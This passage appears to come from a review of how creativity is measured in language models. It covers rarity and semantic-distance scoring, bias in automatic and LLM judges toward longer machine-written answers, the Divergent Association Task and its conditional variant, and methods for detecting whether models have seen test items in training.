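A rarity score depends on which responses are in the sample. Suppose 100 people and 100 runs of a chatbot list uses for a fork. Sixty runs but no people suggest using it as a plant marker, and 15 people but no runs suggest combing hair with it.

If the researchers compare each answer only with the people's answers, a plant marker earns the full three points under Olson and colleagues' rule because none of the people suggested it, while combing hair is common and earns nothing. If they pool the people's and the model's answers, 30 per cent of the sample suggested a plant marker, so it earns nothing, while combing hair falls to 7.5 per cent and earns points. A model that repeats itself from run to run can therefore look very original or very unoriginal, depending on which answers it is compared with.

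Semantic distance needs no sample. A program represents the object and the answer as vectors, lists of numbers that reflect how people use the words, and subtracts the cosine of the angle between the vectors from one. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a shovel to fling tennis balls for a dog to chase. The angle is 68 degrees and its cosine is .37, so the distance is .63.

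The effect of a long answer on this score isn't obvious. Suppose the program adds up the vectors of the answer's words, each of length 1. If every word has a cosine of c with the object, and any two words in the answer have a cosine of q with each other, the distance for an answer of n words is

1 − nc / √(n + n(n − 1)q)

With c = .2 and q = .25, a one-word answer scores .80 and a four-word answer .70. Extra words of the same kind lower the score because adding the word vectors averages out what is peculiar to each word. But a chatbot's extra words may come from another field, such as the sand and pebbles of a miniature garden in a shoe. If these words lower the cosine with the object to c = .1, the four-word answer scores .85, so length alone doesn't determine whether the score rises or falls.

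Semantic distance also doesn't distinguish remote ideas from nonsense. Kucwaj and Kroczek warn that answers such as building a working rocket from a brick can get very high automated scores unless someone removes them first. In one comparison that Domanti and colleagues cite, semantic distance correlated with human ratings at only .20.

### Trained raters and trained scorers

Human raters usually work in pairs or larger groups and give each idea a mark from 1 to 5. They are trained to consider how uncommon the idea is, how far it is from what people usually think of, and how clever it is. Rating by hand takes a long time, so researchers have trained language models to predict the marks.

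The best known of these scorers is Ocsai (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence). Its developers further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on 27,217 AUT answers and their human ratings. Its scores have correlated as highly as .81 with human ratings, and Haase and Hanel used it alongside six human raters in their 2023 study. The developers of the later CLAUS (Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring) model trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. When another team compared both scorers with GPT-4 on answers from people, all three predicted human ratings better than semantic distance did, and Ocsai did best.

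These correlations come mostly from answers that people wrote. They show that a scorer can rank people's ideas roughly as raters would, but not whether it is equally fair to a person's "small bag" and a chatbot's two-sentence pitch, which comparisons between people and models depend on.

### One set of answers, four scorers

Domanti and colleagues tested this by rescoring the shoe and fork answers. The set had 4,813 uses in Italian, of which 3,548 came from ChatGPT-4o and 1,265 from the students. The two human raters had already scored them without knowing their source. The team ran Ocsai and CLAUS on the same answers, had ChatGPT-4o rate them with the human raters' instructions, and converted all the scores to a 1-to-5 scale.

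All three automatic scorers ranked ChatGPT-4o first, ahead of even the more creative students. The team then cut each answer down to its core idea and ran the scorers again. An earlier study, for example, shortened one answer to "Portable Zen Garden", dropping the instructions for filling a shoe with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake.

| Scorer | Version of the answers | ChatGPT-4o | Less creative half | More creative half |
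|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Full | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| Ocsai | Full | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| Ocsai | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | Full | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Full | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

On core ideas, the more creative students moved ahead with every scorer, though the difference was not quite statistically significant with Ocsai (*p* = .051). Domanti and colleagues conclude that the automatic scorers tended to favour machine-written answers, a self-preference bias that disappeared once the researchers controlled for elaboration.

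This conclusion fits ChatGPT-4o's ratings best. Shortening the answers lowered its ratings of its own ideas by 1.43 points and of the students' ideas by only about 0.3. CLAUS's ratings show the same pattern on a smaller scale, falling by 0.29 for ChatGPT-4o and barely changing for the students. Ocsai's ratings don't fit well. ChatGPT-4o's average fell by only 0.10, and its lead over the less creative students grew slightly, from 0.25 to 0.31.

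The human ratings are a weak standard here because the raters gave 94 per cent of all the answers exactly 2.0, so the averages depend on the few exceptions. About 8 per cent of the students' answers (roughly 100) scored above 2, compared with 2 per cent of ChatGPT-4o's (roughly 70). At the top of the scale, 13 of the students' answers and 6 of ChatGPT-4o's scored 4 or more. The students therefore had more outstanding ideas from about a third as many attempts, but this result rests on some 170 of the 4,813 answers. The raters agreed closely (.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows that they recognised the same exceptions, but not that the other 94 per cent were equally original.

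The team also divided the students in half using the same scores it then compared, and did so separately for each scorer, so "the more creative half" is not always the same people. The top half scores above average partly through luck, and a model that exactly matched the average student would lose to one half and beat the other. Domanti and colleagues defend the split on the reasonable ground that a single human average hides how much people differ, but they could have removed most of the luck by sorting the students by their shoe answers and comparing them on the fork.

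Without the split, the human raters still scored the students slightly higher than ChatGPT-4o, at about 2.05 against 1.99. The three automatic scorers produced different results for the same short core ideas. On Ocsai, the students averaged around 2.6 or 2.7 across both halves, below ChatGPT-4o's 2.77. On CLAUS the two were about level, and with ChatGPT-4o as the rater the students were clearly ahead. These figures are rough because the paper gives averages only for each half.

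### Length or self-preference?

An earlier experiment by Min Tang and colleagues found the same conflict between human and automatic scorers. They had 202 university students in Germany find uses for a fork and a pair of trousers and imagine a world without food. Some worked in pairs, and others with Google or ChatGPT. Dolan (2025) reports in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* that human judges rated the pairs' ideas as the most original and clever, while the automatic scorer gave higher scores to the ideas students produced with ChatGPT.

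The scorer was Ocsai, and the researchers traced the reversal to the length of the answers. Dolan reports that ChatGPT's advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Domanti and colleagues describe the same result more cautiously, as a significant reduction. Tang and colleagues measured elaboration by counting characters and corrected for it statistically, which is less precise than extracting the core idea from each answer. If longer answers also tend to contain better ideas, the correction removes some of the difference in quality along with the bias.

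Vikram Arora and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method of scoring only the core idea, got a different result. Ocsai still rated the ideas of ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 as more original than people's. Domanti and colleagues suggest that this is because Arora and colleagues compared the models with people as a single group. Domanti and colleagues' own figures support this explanation, since Ocsai also puts ChatGPT-4o's core ideas above the average of all 81 students. The two studies therefore mostly agree when both use Ocsai to compare models with people as a single group. Differences between the models, the objects or the people could also have contributed to the different results. Neither study shows whether Ocsai is right about the core ideas, since no human raters are known to have scored them.

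The effect may also be a general preference for detail rather than self-preference. That explains both raters more simply, because ChatGPT-4o was rating its own answers but CLAUS, which is built on another developer's model, had none in the set. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues tested self-preference more directly by having GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash write 300 uses for five everyday objects and then rate all of them. No model favoured its own answers.

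The prompts in that study specified uses five words long, so length could hardly influence the ratings. The result is what one would expect if length caused the bias. But models wrote all 300 answers, so the result does not show whether the four judges would favour models over people.

Whether extra detail should count depends partly on what creativity is. The AUT has a separate elaboration score, so a scorer that rewards detail under originality counts it twice. But detail can also show that an idea would work. "Portable Zen Garden" is an odd phrase on its own, and the sand and the toothpick rake explain how a shoe could become one. Without that explanation, a rater has less evidence for judging whether the idea is effective.

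### Severe judges and shared bias

In Al Rabeyah and colleagues' study, LLM judges agreed well, with average rank correlations between pairs of judges from .77 to .87, but the conditions made agreement easier. The researchers had prompted for common, creative and highly creative uses, so the answers ranged from applying make-up with a cotton swab to making a tiny mop for a doll's house. They also averaged the ratings of five answers at a time before comparing judges, which removes much of the disagreement over single ideas. They checked accuracy against the prompts rather than against human ratings, assuming that asking for highly creative uses had produced highly creative answers.

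Beaty and colleagues measured how closely judges agreed on individual answers in AGC-Bench. The judges were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini, and two of the three rated each of the 92,080 answers. Their rank correlations ranged from .88 on a creative writing task down to .30 on "shower thoughts", which are short, funny observations about everyday life. All three pairs of judges disagreed most on the same kinds of task, so the cause is probably that such answers are hard to judge, not that one judge is poor.

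The judges also differed in severity. To correct for this, the team used a statistical model that creativity researchers had adapted from educational testing:

P(the rating reaches a given mark) = σ(α(θ − β))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β is how strict the judge is about giving that mark, and α is how sharply the judge separates good answers from poor ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The typical β was .04 for Gemini, −.46 for Grok and −.90 for GPT-4.1 mini. If α is 1, an answer with θ = 0 reaches the mark 49 per cent of the time with Gemini, 61 per cent with Grok and 71 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini. An answer could therefore look better just because a more lenient judge rated it.

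The correction estimates each judge's β and removes its effect. Here it hardly changed the order of the models, and the corrected order correlated .95 with the order from a single judge. But the correction can only remove differences between the judges. If all three give machine-written answers the same bonus d, the formula contains θ + d instead of θ, so the fitted quality includes the bonus. This makes little difference to a ranking of models, because every answer gets the bonus, but it could decide a comparison with people, whose answers don't get it.

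Beaty and colleagues trained a scorer, AGC-Judge, on 48,299 of the corrected ratings, with no human answers or human ratings in the training data. On the tasks that both people and models did, it gave models an average of 33.5 and people an average of 22.1 on a scale from 10 to 50, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. But on the word-based scores for the same tasks, with the effect of length removed, people held about their expected share of the top thirty places.

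The team then revised AGC-Judge's prompt to describe the bias, ask for a focus on the underlying idea, and label each answer as human or machine-written. The gap shrank by about a third, to 7.4 points. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap is bias, because no people rated those answers. The labels also mean the rating is no longer blind, so the judge may just be adding points to answers labeled human.

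In another test, Grok rewrote 50 answers, turning human answers into polished chatbot prose and model answers into a casual style while keeping every idea. AGC-Judge's ratings rose by about half a point or less after either kind of rewrite. Polish alone seems to matter little, although 50 answers is a small sample. Because the rewrites kept every idea, the test did not measure the effect of the extra detail that Domanti and colleagues removed.

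The clearest measure of the bias comes from 718 very short stories that William Orwig and colleagues had collected from people, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Human raters gave GPT-4's stories an average of 2.94 out of 5 and people's stories 2.93. A GPT judge gave them 3.92 and 3.09, which widened GPT-4's lead from 0.01 to 0.83. Yet that judge's ratings correlated .66 with the human ratings across all the stories, which many researchers would accept as validation. AGC-Judge's ratings correlated .65 with the human ratings and still put GPT-4 ahead by 0.51. A scorer can therefore rank individual stories in roughly the same order as human raters and still consistently overrate the stories from one source.

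### Human raters as the standard

The claim that an automatic scorer overrates chatbots assumes that human raters are right. This is a reasonable starting point because, on the product view, no criterion is more basic than the judgement of people who know the task. Ocsai and CLAUS were also trained on human ratings, so it is hard to see why they would be a better guide when they disagree with careful raters.

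But the human ratings in these studies are far from ideal. Two university students rated all 4,813 of the shoe and fork answers, and Domanti and colleagues list fatigue and personal taste among the known problems of human scoring. Raters marking thousands of ideas may settle into giving a 2 unless something stands out. The team let ChatGPT-4o rate on a scale from 10 to 50 so that it could make finer distinctions, but the human raters had only five marks.

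Blinding may also work less well than it seems. The students' answers were transcripts of speech, and a rater who has used a chatbot could probably recognise many of the machine-written answers. Some of the students' small lead could therefore come from raters' usual preference for human work.

Human raters do not always favour people, though. In Koivisto and Grassini's comparison, blind raters scored the chatbots well above people, even though the chatbots' ideas were just as short. This result most likely differs from Domanti's because of how the people were tested. Koivisto and Grassini's participants had 30 seconds to type, while Domanti's students had three minutes to talk, and Carolus and colleagues showed that people's best answers improve with more time and clearer instructions.

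The severity model used to calibrate LLM judges could also calibrate human raters. A larger panel, with several people rating each answer on a finer scale, would show which raters are lenient and how much they disagree about ordinary ideas. If some raters saw the full shoe and fork answers and others saw only the core ideas, the results would also show whether people reward length as the automatic scorers do.

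## What tests of word distance reward

A program scores the Divergent Association Task (DAT) by applying a fixed formula to the nouns a test-taker names, using a set of word vectors. This means a human rater's liking for polished answers can't affect the result. The formula is the same for people and models, but it also gives high scores to lists that took no creativity to produce.

### The formula

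For a list of n words, the score is

DAT = 100 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

Here vᵢ is the vector for word i, and the sum runs over all pairs of different words. It counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the divisor is n(n − 1).

If someone names three words and the cosines between them are .1, .2 and .3, the distances are .9, .8 and .7, their mean is .8, and the score is 80. The real test scores seven words, which make 21 pairs. Olson and colleagues show the distances for a typical list, which scored 78. On this scale, bag and shoes are 50 apart, burger and feast are 61 apart, and office and feast are 92 apart. In their example of a very high score (95), no two words are closer than 85.

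Olson and colleagues give 200 as the highest possible score, but only a list of two words could reach it. If each of the n word vectors has length 1, the squared length of their sum equals n plus all the cosines in the formula. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine can't fall below −1/(n − 1). For seven words that is −1/6, which caps the score at about 117. In practice scores almost never pass 100, the score of seven words whose vectors are all at right angles. Opposites such as day and night get low scores because people use them in the same contexts.

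### Where the word vectors come from

Olson and colleagues used GloVe, a method that counts how often words occur near one another in a body of text, in this case billions of web pages. It then turns the counts into vectors, so that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. Each word has only one vector, so the bank of a river and a bank that lends money share the same vector, as Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) point out in *S-DAT*.

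Rare words cause a bigger problem. They appear only a few times in GloVe's training text, so their vectors are partly noise. The vectors have 300 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, with a cosine usually within about .06 of zero. A badly estimated vector therefore scores as distant from nearly every other word. If a list scores 78 and the test-taker swaps one word for a word like this, six of the 21 distances rise to about 100 and the score rises by about six points, nearly one standard deviation among people.

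Because very specific words inflate the score, Olson and colleagues told people to avoid technical terms and names, and accepted only words from a common dictionary. Unusual words that meet these rules still raise the score. The list that scored 95 includes "prickle", surely its least common word. The six distances that involve it average 101, and the other fifteen average 93. Some of that gap may be genuine, since few people talk about prickles and tickets together, but the score doesn't distinguish an unusual association from a poorly estimated vector.

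Chen and Ding (2023) measured how much word rarity affects scores in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, which compared five models with 8,572 people from Olson and colleagues' data. Among the people, lists with rarer words tended to score higher. With randomness switched off, GPT-4 scored 89.1, higher than 96 per cent of the people. When Chen and Ding controlled for word frequency, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still beat the average person, but GPT-4's lead shrank because part of it had come from choosing rarer words.

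Nakajima and colleagues replaced GloVe with Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a neural network that turns a text into a vector. SBERT builds an unfamiliar word out of smaller pieces that were common in its training data, so its vectors for rare words are more stable. Word rarity had much less effect on SBERT scores than on GloVe scores. The two methods ranked models similarly but not identically (a rank correlation of .73).

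Researchers haven't settled on which word vectors to use. *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* scores people's lists with a third kind, Word2vec, and Haase and colleagues tested eight newer models before choosing a multilingual one from IBM. A score of 80 in one study therefore may not mean the same as 80 in another.

### Random nouns, a greedy program and a prompt that names the test

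Nakajima and colleagues collected 500 lists from each of fifteen models at up to three temperatures and scored them with SBERT. They compared these with 500 lists of nouns drawn at random from WordNet, an English dictionary database. No model family scored higher than the random lists at any temperature. The switch from GloVe to SBERT doesn't explain this, because Chen and Ding had already found that random WordNet nouns outscored most people and most models under GloVe.

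The random lists had an unfair advantage because they were drawn from WordNet, which is full of species, chemicals and other technical terms, while the prompt told the models to avoid specialised vocabulary. When Nakajima and colleagues scored 500 random lists with GloVe for a related test, they rejected twelve because at least four of the ten words were missing from GloVe's huge vocabulary. A fairer baseline would draw at random from everyday nouns. It would probably score lower but might still beat many models, since two nouns picked at random are seldom closely related.

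Schapiro and colleagues wrote a greedy program that does better than chance. It starts with a random noun from a vocabulary of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average cosine similarity to the words already chosen. Over 120 runs its lists averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for 55 language models and 78.4 for people.

These three figures are not quite on the same scale. Schapiro and colleagues averaged the program's and the models' scores over three sets of vectors, but for people they had only the GloVe scores that Olson and colleagues had published for 141 students. By GloVe alone, the 55 models average about 84.5, so they lead the students by about six points rather than three. The size of the lead also depends on which people are sampled. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average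 of 80.9 for a pooled sample of 26,585 people, with all ten words scored instead of seven.

The program's margin is large enough to remain after these corrections, but the program can look up the distances between words while it chooses them, which no human test-taker can do. Its score shows that a mechanical search can do very well on the test, but it doesn't show that language models do anything similar.

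Nakajima and colleagues also asked models for "10 words that maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score". Most model families scored higher with this prompt than with the ordinary instructions. Naming the test had also raised models' scores in the earlier study by Haase and colleagues. Nakajima and colleagues treat the new prompt as a second non-creative baseline, arguing that it makes a model optimize for the score itself.

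That label is debatable, because telling people to be creative also raises their scores, and psychologists don't usually regard that as cheating. The new prompt also left out the rule against specialised vocabulary, so some of the gain may come from rarer words. The result still shows that a model's score depends on whether it recognises the test, which is a weakness in a measure of creativity.

### Why random answers matter less for people

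The DAT may be a reasonable test of people even though randomly drawn words score high on it. Someone who has just written "cat" thinks of "dog" more easily than "thimble", and has to get past closely related words to reach a distant one. Olson and colleagues cite two theories of how creative people do this. Their memories may link remote ideas more readily, or they may be better at suppressing obvious associations. Under either theory, people's scores differ because some people are better at getting past related words. Drawing words at random involves no associations to get past, so a random draw's high score doesn't show what the test measures in people.

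This protection is incomplete even for people, who can deliberately pick rare words or use rhymes. Such shortcuts may be one reason the DAT agreed better with the Alternative Uses Test after Olson and colleagues excluded students who used a strategy or ignored the instructions.

Chen and Ding argue that the protection extends to models. Language models learn from human text, so they should pick up the same associations between words and have to overcome them too. Chen and Ding tested this by asking models to write ten nouns, to write ten nouns randomly, or to follow the DAT instructions. When simply asked for ten nouns, models tended to produce related words, unlike a random draw from a dictionary. The other two prompts gave more varied lists.

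That is evidence against the idea that models score well by accident, but it doesn't show how they avoid related words. Schapiro and colleagues list three possibilities. A model may have memorised a list of distant words, learned something like the greedy search, or have a general capacity for remote association. Only the last should help it with other creative tasks. Memorisation is plausible, since some models use the same few words in nearly every list.

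Models also have a temperature setting, a source of random variety that people lack. Chen and Ding found that raising it increased the DAT scores of every model except GPT-4 but also produced more invalid answers. Nakajima and colleagues found no consistent effect in later models. When a higher temperature does raise scores, part of the score comes from the same randomness that makes randomly chosen dictionary nouns score high.

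Scores on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) still carry some information about language models, since Schapiro and colleagues found that models with higher DAT scores also tend to do better on creative writing benchmarks. But the usual reason for trusting the test is that people have to work against their own associations to score well. That reason can't be assumed to apply to a language model, which may have other ways of getting a high score.

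### The Conditional DAT

Nakajima and colleagues responded with the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT), a test that random nouns should fail. It follows a 2018 study by David Heinen and Dan Johnson in which people answered a noun with a verb. Random answers were the most novel and the least appropriate, common answers were the reverse, and creative answers fell in between.

In the CDAT, the model receives a cue word and has to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but still associated with the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole, difference, separation, aggregate, coalition, relationship and inclusion. The program takes the first seven valid words and works out two numbers. Novelty is the ordinary DAT score of the seven words. Relevance is the average over those words of

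100 × (1 + cos(cue, word))

so a word at right angles to the cue scores 100, and a word with a cosine of .4 scores 140.

The researchers repeat this for 539 cues, then test statistically whether the model's relevance scores are reliably higher than those of randomly drawn nouns. If they are, the model's CDAT score is its average novelty over all the cues. If not, they exclude the model from the ranking.

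This threshold applies to a whole model, not to each word, so an irrelevant word still adds to the novelty of a model that passes. It is also low. With about 500 lists in each group, a model passes if its words are about a fifth of a standard deviation more relevant than random ones. All fifteen models passed at every temperature, so the threshold did not affect the ranking. Schapiro and colleagues, who used only 50 cues and higher temperatures, found that Qwen3 14B never passed.

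Smaller, faster models generally had the highest CDAT scores, while larger ones gave more relevant but less varied words. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that training the larger models to follow instructions and behave safely makes them more predictable. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't compare versions of one model with and without that training.

Zhuo and colleagues ran the ordinary DAT, which has no cue word, 700 times on each of 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters (the sizes of the commercial models are estimates). Larger models scored higher, by about 1.5 points for each tenfold increase in size, with gains that shrank as models grew. Adding a cue word therefore seems to reverse the advantage of size.

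Some of that reversal is built into the geometry. Words that all lie close to the cue can't lie very far from each other. If each word has a cosine of c with the cue, the average cosine between the words is

c² + (1 − c²)q

where q is the average cosine between the words once the direction they share with the cue has been removed. If q is zero, a model with c = .4 can score 84 for novelty, but one with c = .6 can score only 64. The model that follows the instruction to stay with the cue more closely gets the lower score.

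Schapiro and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2022, scored 72.7 on the CDAT, and the much newer GPT-5.4 scored 68.6. Their relevance scores were 132.9 and 143.7, which correspond to c values of about .33 and .44. Solving for q gives about .19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and .15 for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's words are more varied once we set aside what they share with the cue. This reverses the order of the two models, though the calculation is rough because it uses averages over many lists.

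Nakajima and colleagues partly allow for this by plotting novelty against relevance. Both small and large models are among those that no other model beats on both measures. The plot is a better summary than the single score because the score ignores differences in relevance above the threshold.

### What the cue word doesn't add

The CDAT prevents a purely random list from scoring best, but relevance is a weak substitute for usefulness. "Separation" is related to "unity" because people use the words in similar contexts, but it doesn't have a problem to solve. A noun associated with a cue therefore can't fail the way a proposed use for a brick fails when the brick is too heavy.

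Semantic distance tracks novelty much better than creativity. In noun-and-verb association tasks, *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* found that distance agreed almost perfectly with human ratings of novelty, across five sets of word vectors, but only moderately with ratings of creativity.

The CDAT's human comparison relies on only 99 usable lists from eleven educated adults in the researchers' own circles. Nine of them were native Dutch speakers, although the test is in English. When two people answered the same cue, the novelty of their lists showed no agreement, so the average is a weak basis for judging which models are most like people. Nakajima and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory.

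The choice of vectors also remains a problem. The models' CDAT rankings agreed closely under SBERT, GloVe and a similar method called fastText (rank correlations from .87 to .96), but rankings under BERT, the older network from which SBERT was developed, were unrelated to all three. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that BERT's vectors crowd into a few directions, which distorts the angles between them. This is a good reason to avoid BERT here, but researchers still have to decide which vectors represent meaning well before they can interpret the score.

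### The defence that the DAT measures one component

Defenders of the DAT can reply that it was never a test of creativity as a whole. McGill University's *Measuring creativity, one word at a time* (2021), which announced the test, described it as a measure of "one aspect of creative potential". Haase and colleagues likewise present their multilingual version as a proxy for one part of creativity.

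This is a good answer to the complaint that the DAT ignores usefulness. A test of one component doesn't have to measure the others, just as a spelling test doesn't have to measure grammar. There is some evidence that, in people, this component is related to the others. Olson and colleagues also asked students to find a word that links two others, such as "neck" for "giraffe" and "scarf". Students with higher DAT scores found somewhat more appropriate links (correlations of .22 and .23 in the two unscreened samples).

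This defence doesn't account for the random-noun result. A program that draws words from a dictionary has no capacity for remote association, so a high score alone can't establish even that one component. Defenders would need to show that models score higher because they are better at making remote associations, not because they use rarer words or remember a good list. Chen and Ding made a start on this with control prompts and a correction for rare words, but they tested only a handful of models from 2023.

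## Whether models have seen the test items

A model can do well on the DAT by repeating a good list of words from its training data, and the same worry applies to every published test. Psychologists print test items in journal articles, lecturers put them in course notes and magazines turn them into quizzes. A model's training data is contaminated if it contains such items, their answers or discussion of the test. How much contamination matters depends on what the data contains and how testers score the answers.

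### What can leak

An item that leaks without its answer does little harm. A model that has read the bat-and-ball question still has to work out what the ball costs. If the text also gives the answer, five cents, the model can repeat it without doing any arithmetic. A model may also have read a scoring guide, which explains what earns points, or a published list of common and rare answers. It may even have read so many puzzles of one kind that it can handle a new one by recognising the format.

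Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tried to separate some of these forms of contamination. They tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values and morals. Asked to recite an item from its number, the models produced text that was on average no closer to the real wording than a short definition of the trait. When an item's key word was removed, the models filled it in 39 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. Nearly all the models could tell which trait an item measured, and the newest could choose answers that produced a requested score almost exactly.

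Han and colleagues count too much as contamination. They include a model's ability to match a questionnaire item to its trait, but anyone who knows what "reserved" means can match it to extraversion without having seen the questionnaire. Filling in an item's missing key word is better evidence of contamination, but a good guesser can sometimes do that too, and the team concedes that it has no uncontaminated model to compare with.

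On the Remote Associates Test, a leaked answer helps with one item, and a researcher can remove the benefit by replacing that item. The Alternative Uses Test has no correct answer to leak, but a model can earn points with any unusual use it has read about. Olson and colleagues' own article gives dental floss as a three-point use for a rubber band. If testers compare answers only with those of people who haven't read the article, a model can answer "dental floss" in every run and get three points each time.

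A model can also give the same unusual use for different objects. In 2022 GPT-3 suggested making a tin can into a mini Zen garden, and the later set of uses for a shoe included a portable Zen garden. This may be recall or just a habit of combining things in the same way, and the score is the same in both cases. Recall is harder to detect here than in the bat-and-ball problem, where answering "five cents" after the prices have been changed reveals a memorized answer.

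The DAT is the most exposed in one respect, because it has only one item, so one good list works every time.

### How researchers look for leaks

The most direct method is to search for the items. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained much of its wording and the correct answer. They found that 13.8 per cent were contaminated, which they consider a lower bound because a search engine doesn't cover everything in a training corpus. But a match doesn't show that a model was trained on the question, since its developer may not have used that page.

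A few developers publish their training data, which allows a better search. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, for 15-word passages from a set of well-known maths problems, and found just over half of the problems that were long enough to search for. But finding an item in the corpus doesn't show that a model remembers it. The successor model, Olmo 3, came close to completing only 1 of the 28 problems found in a large collection of web text, and 16 of the 163 found in neither collection. The comparison is imperfect because Olmo 3's corpus isn't searchable and its developers had removed test questions from part of it.

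When the training data is secret, researchers can give a model the beginning of an item and see whether it produces the rest. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a school maths problem that includes the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model completes "Jerica is" with "twice Louis' age", it has very likely seen the problem, because nothing in the opening suggests Louis.

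Asking a model to complete a test item can wrongly suggest that it has seen the item before if the ending is easy to guess. Anand gave seven models the first 80 per cent of problems from a 2026 maths contest held after all of them had been trained. They still reproduced the ending word for word in 6.2 per cent of cases, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" remained. They never did so when given only 60 per cent of the problem.

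Asking a model to complete a test question also misses some contamination. One maths model in an earlier study exactly reproduced the endings of 54.6 per cent of the well-known problems. A model that DeepSeek built by training it further reproduced only 2.6 per cent, though it may have kept much of the benefit of having seen them. The method often doesn't work on commercial models. *KMMMU* (2026) tested three of them on Korean exam questions, and they mostly refused to continue the questions or continued them inaccurately.

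Completion tests are nearly useless for the AUT, because an instruction to list creative uses for a brick is so short and ordinary that a model could complete it without having seen the test.

A related method shows the model several versions of an item and asks it to pick the original. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) applied this to published descriptions of places, with three altered versions of each. GPT-6 Luna favoured the original 47.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It favoured the unaltered version equally often for unpublished descriptions that the researchers had written, so it was probably responding to smoother wording rather than remembering the text. *CresOWLve* (2026), a benchmark of creative problem solving, used a similar quiz and concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro had probably seen the Russian version of its questions. The benchmark is a related kind of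 test, but its questions have right answers.

Reddy M and Karmakar's study also lacks a proper control. They hid a word in each MMLU question or one of its wrong answers, asked six models to restore it, and concluded that the models had memorised some information about 72.5 per cent of the questions. Their baseline was a random guess, which is almost never right. But language models are good at guessing words from context, so a fair baseline would be their success rate on questions they can't have seen.

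Researchers can avoid having to detect whether a model has seen the test items by writing new ones and keeping them private. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used a program to generate 383 logic problems from a theory of human reasoning errors. They set the problems in invented worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory where cosmic dust is "transmuting". A model can't have memorised the answers to these problems, though it may know the underlying type of puzzle.

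In *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, Qiu and Hu (2025) propose a creativity test in which a model builds chains of 20 associated words from each of 110 starting words. They say the test avoids contamination, and it is hard to see what a leaked answer would look like. But they didn't check for contamination, and their starting words are now public. New items also need their own validation, because the evidence supporting the old ones doesn't carry over.

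### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Rewording known items is a middle option between detecting old leaks and writing a new test. The Cognitive Reflection Test shows what rewording can reveal. The original test has three questions, one of which is the bat-and-ball problem. Another asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The third describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and asks when the patch covered half the lake.

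In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) reword this problem in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*. In their version, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, the food processor costs $40 more, and the model must find the price of the rice cooker. The answer is (200 − 40)/2, or $80, but GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer, $160. Remembering "five cents" from the original problem doesn't help a model solve this version.

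The published study that followed, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), used 150 new questions, 50 modelled on each original, because the original questions and their solutions were probably in the models' training data. The strongest version of GPT-3 solved 5 per cent, ChatGPT-3.5 59 per cent and ChatGPT-4 96 per cent. The 455 people in the study, who each answered a few of the questions, got 38 per cent right. So by 2023 the best model's success did not depend on having memorised the original answers.

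Performance on new puzzles could still have depended on knowing the format. Hagendorff and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3 solved examples before each question. On the widget type, where the answer is the time stated in the question, two examples raised its accuracy from 2 to 92 per cent. On the lily-pad type, where the answer is the total minus one, seven examples raised it from 12 to 92 per cent. On the bat-and-ball type, 30 examples raised it from 0 to 78 per cent. A model that has met enough of these puzzles in training could therefore solve new ones by applying a learned method, and the researchers accept that some models may have done so.

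They also wrote 50 questions that each contain a false assumption, similar to asking where whales have their gills. These questions vary much more in subject, so no simple method solves them all, yet ChatGPT-4 answered 88 per cent correctly, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3. That result is harder to explain by familiarity with a format.

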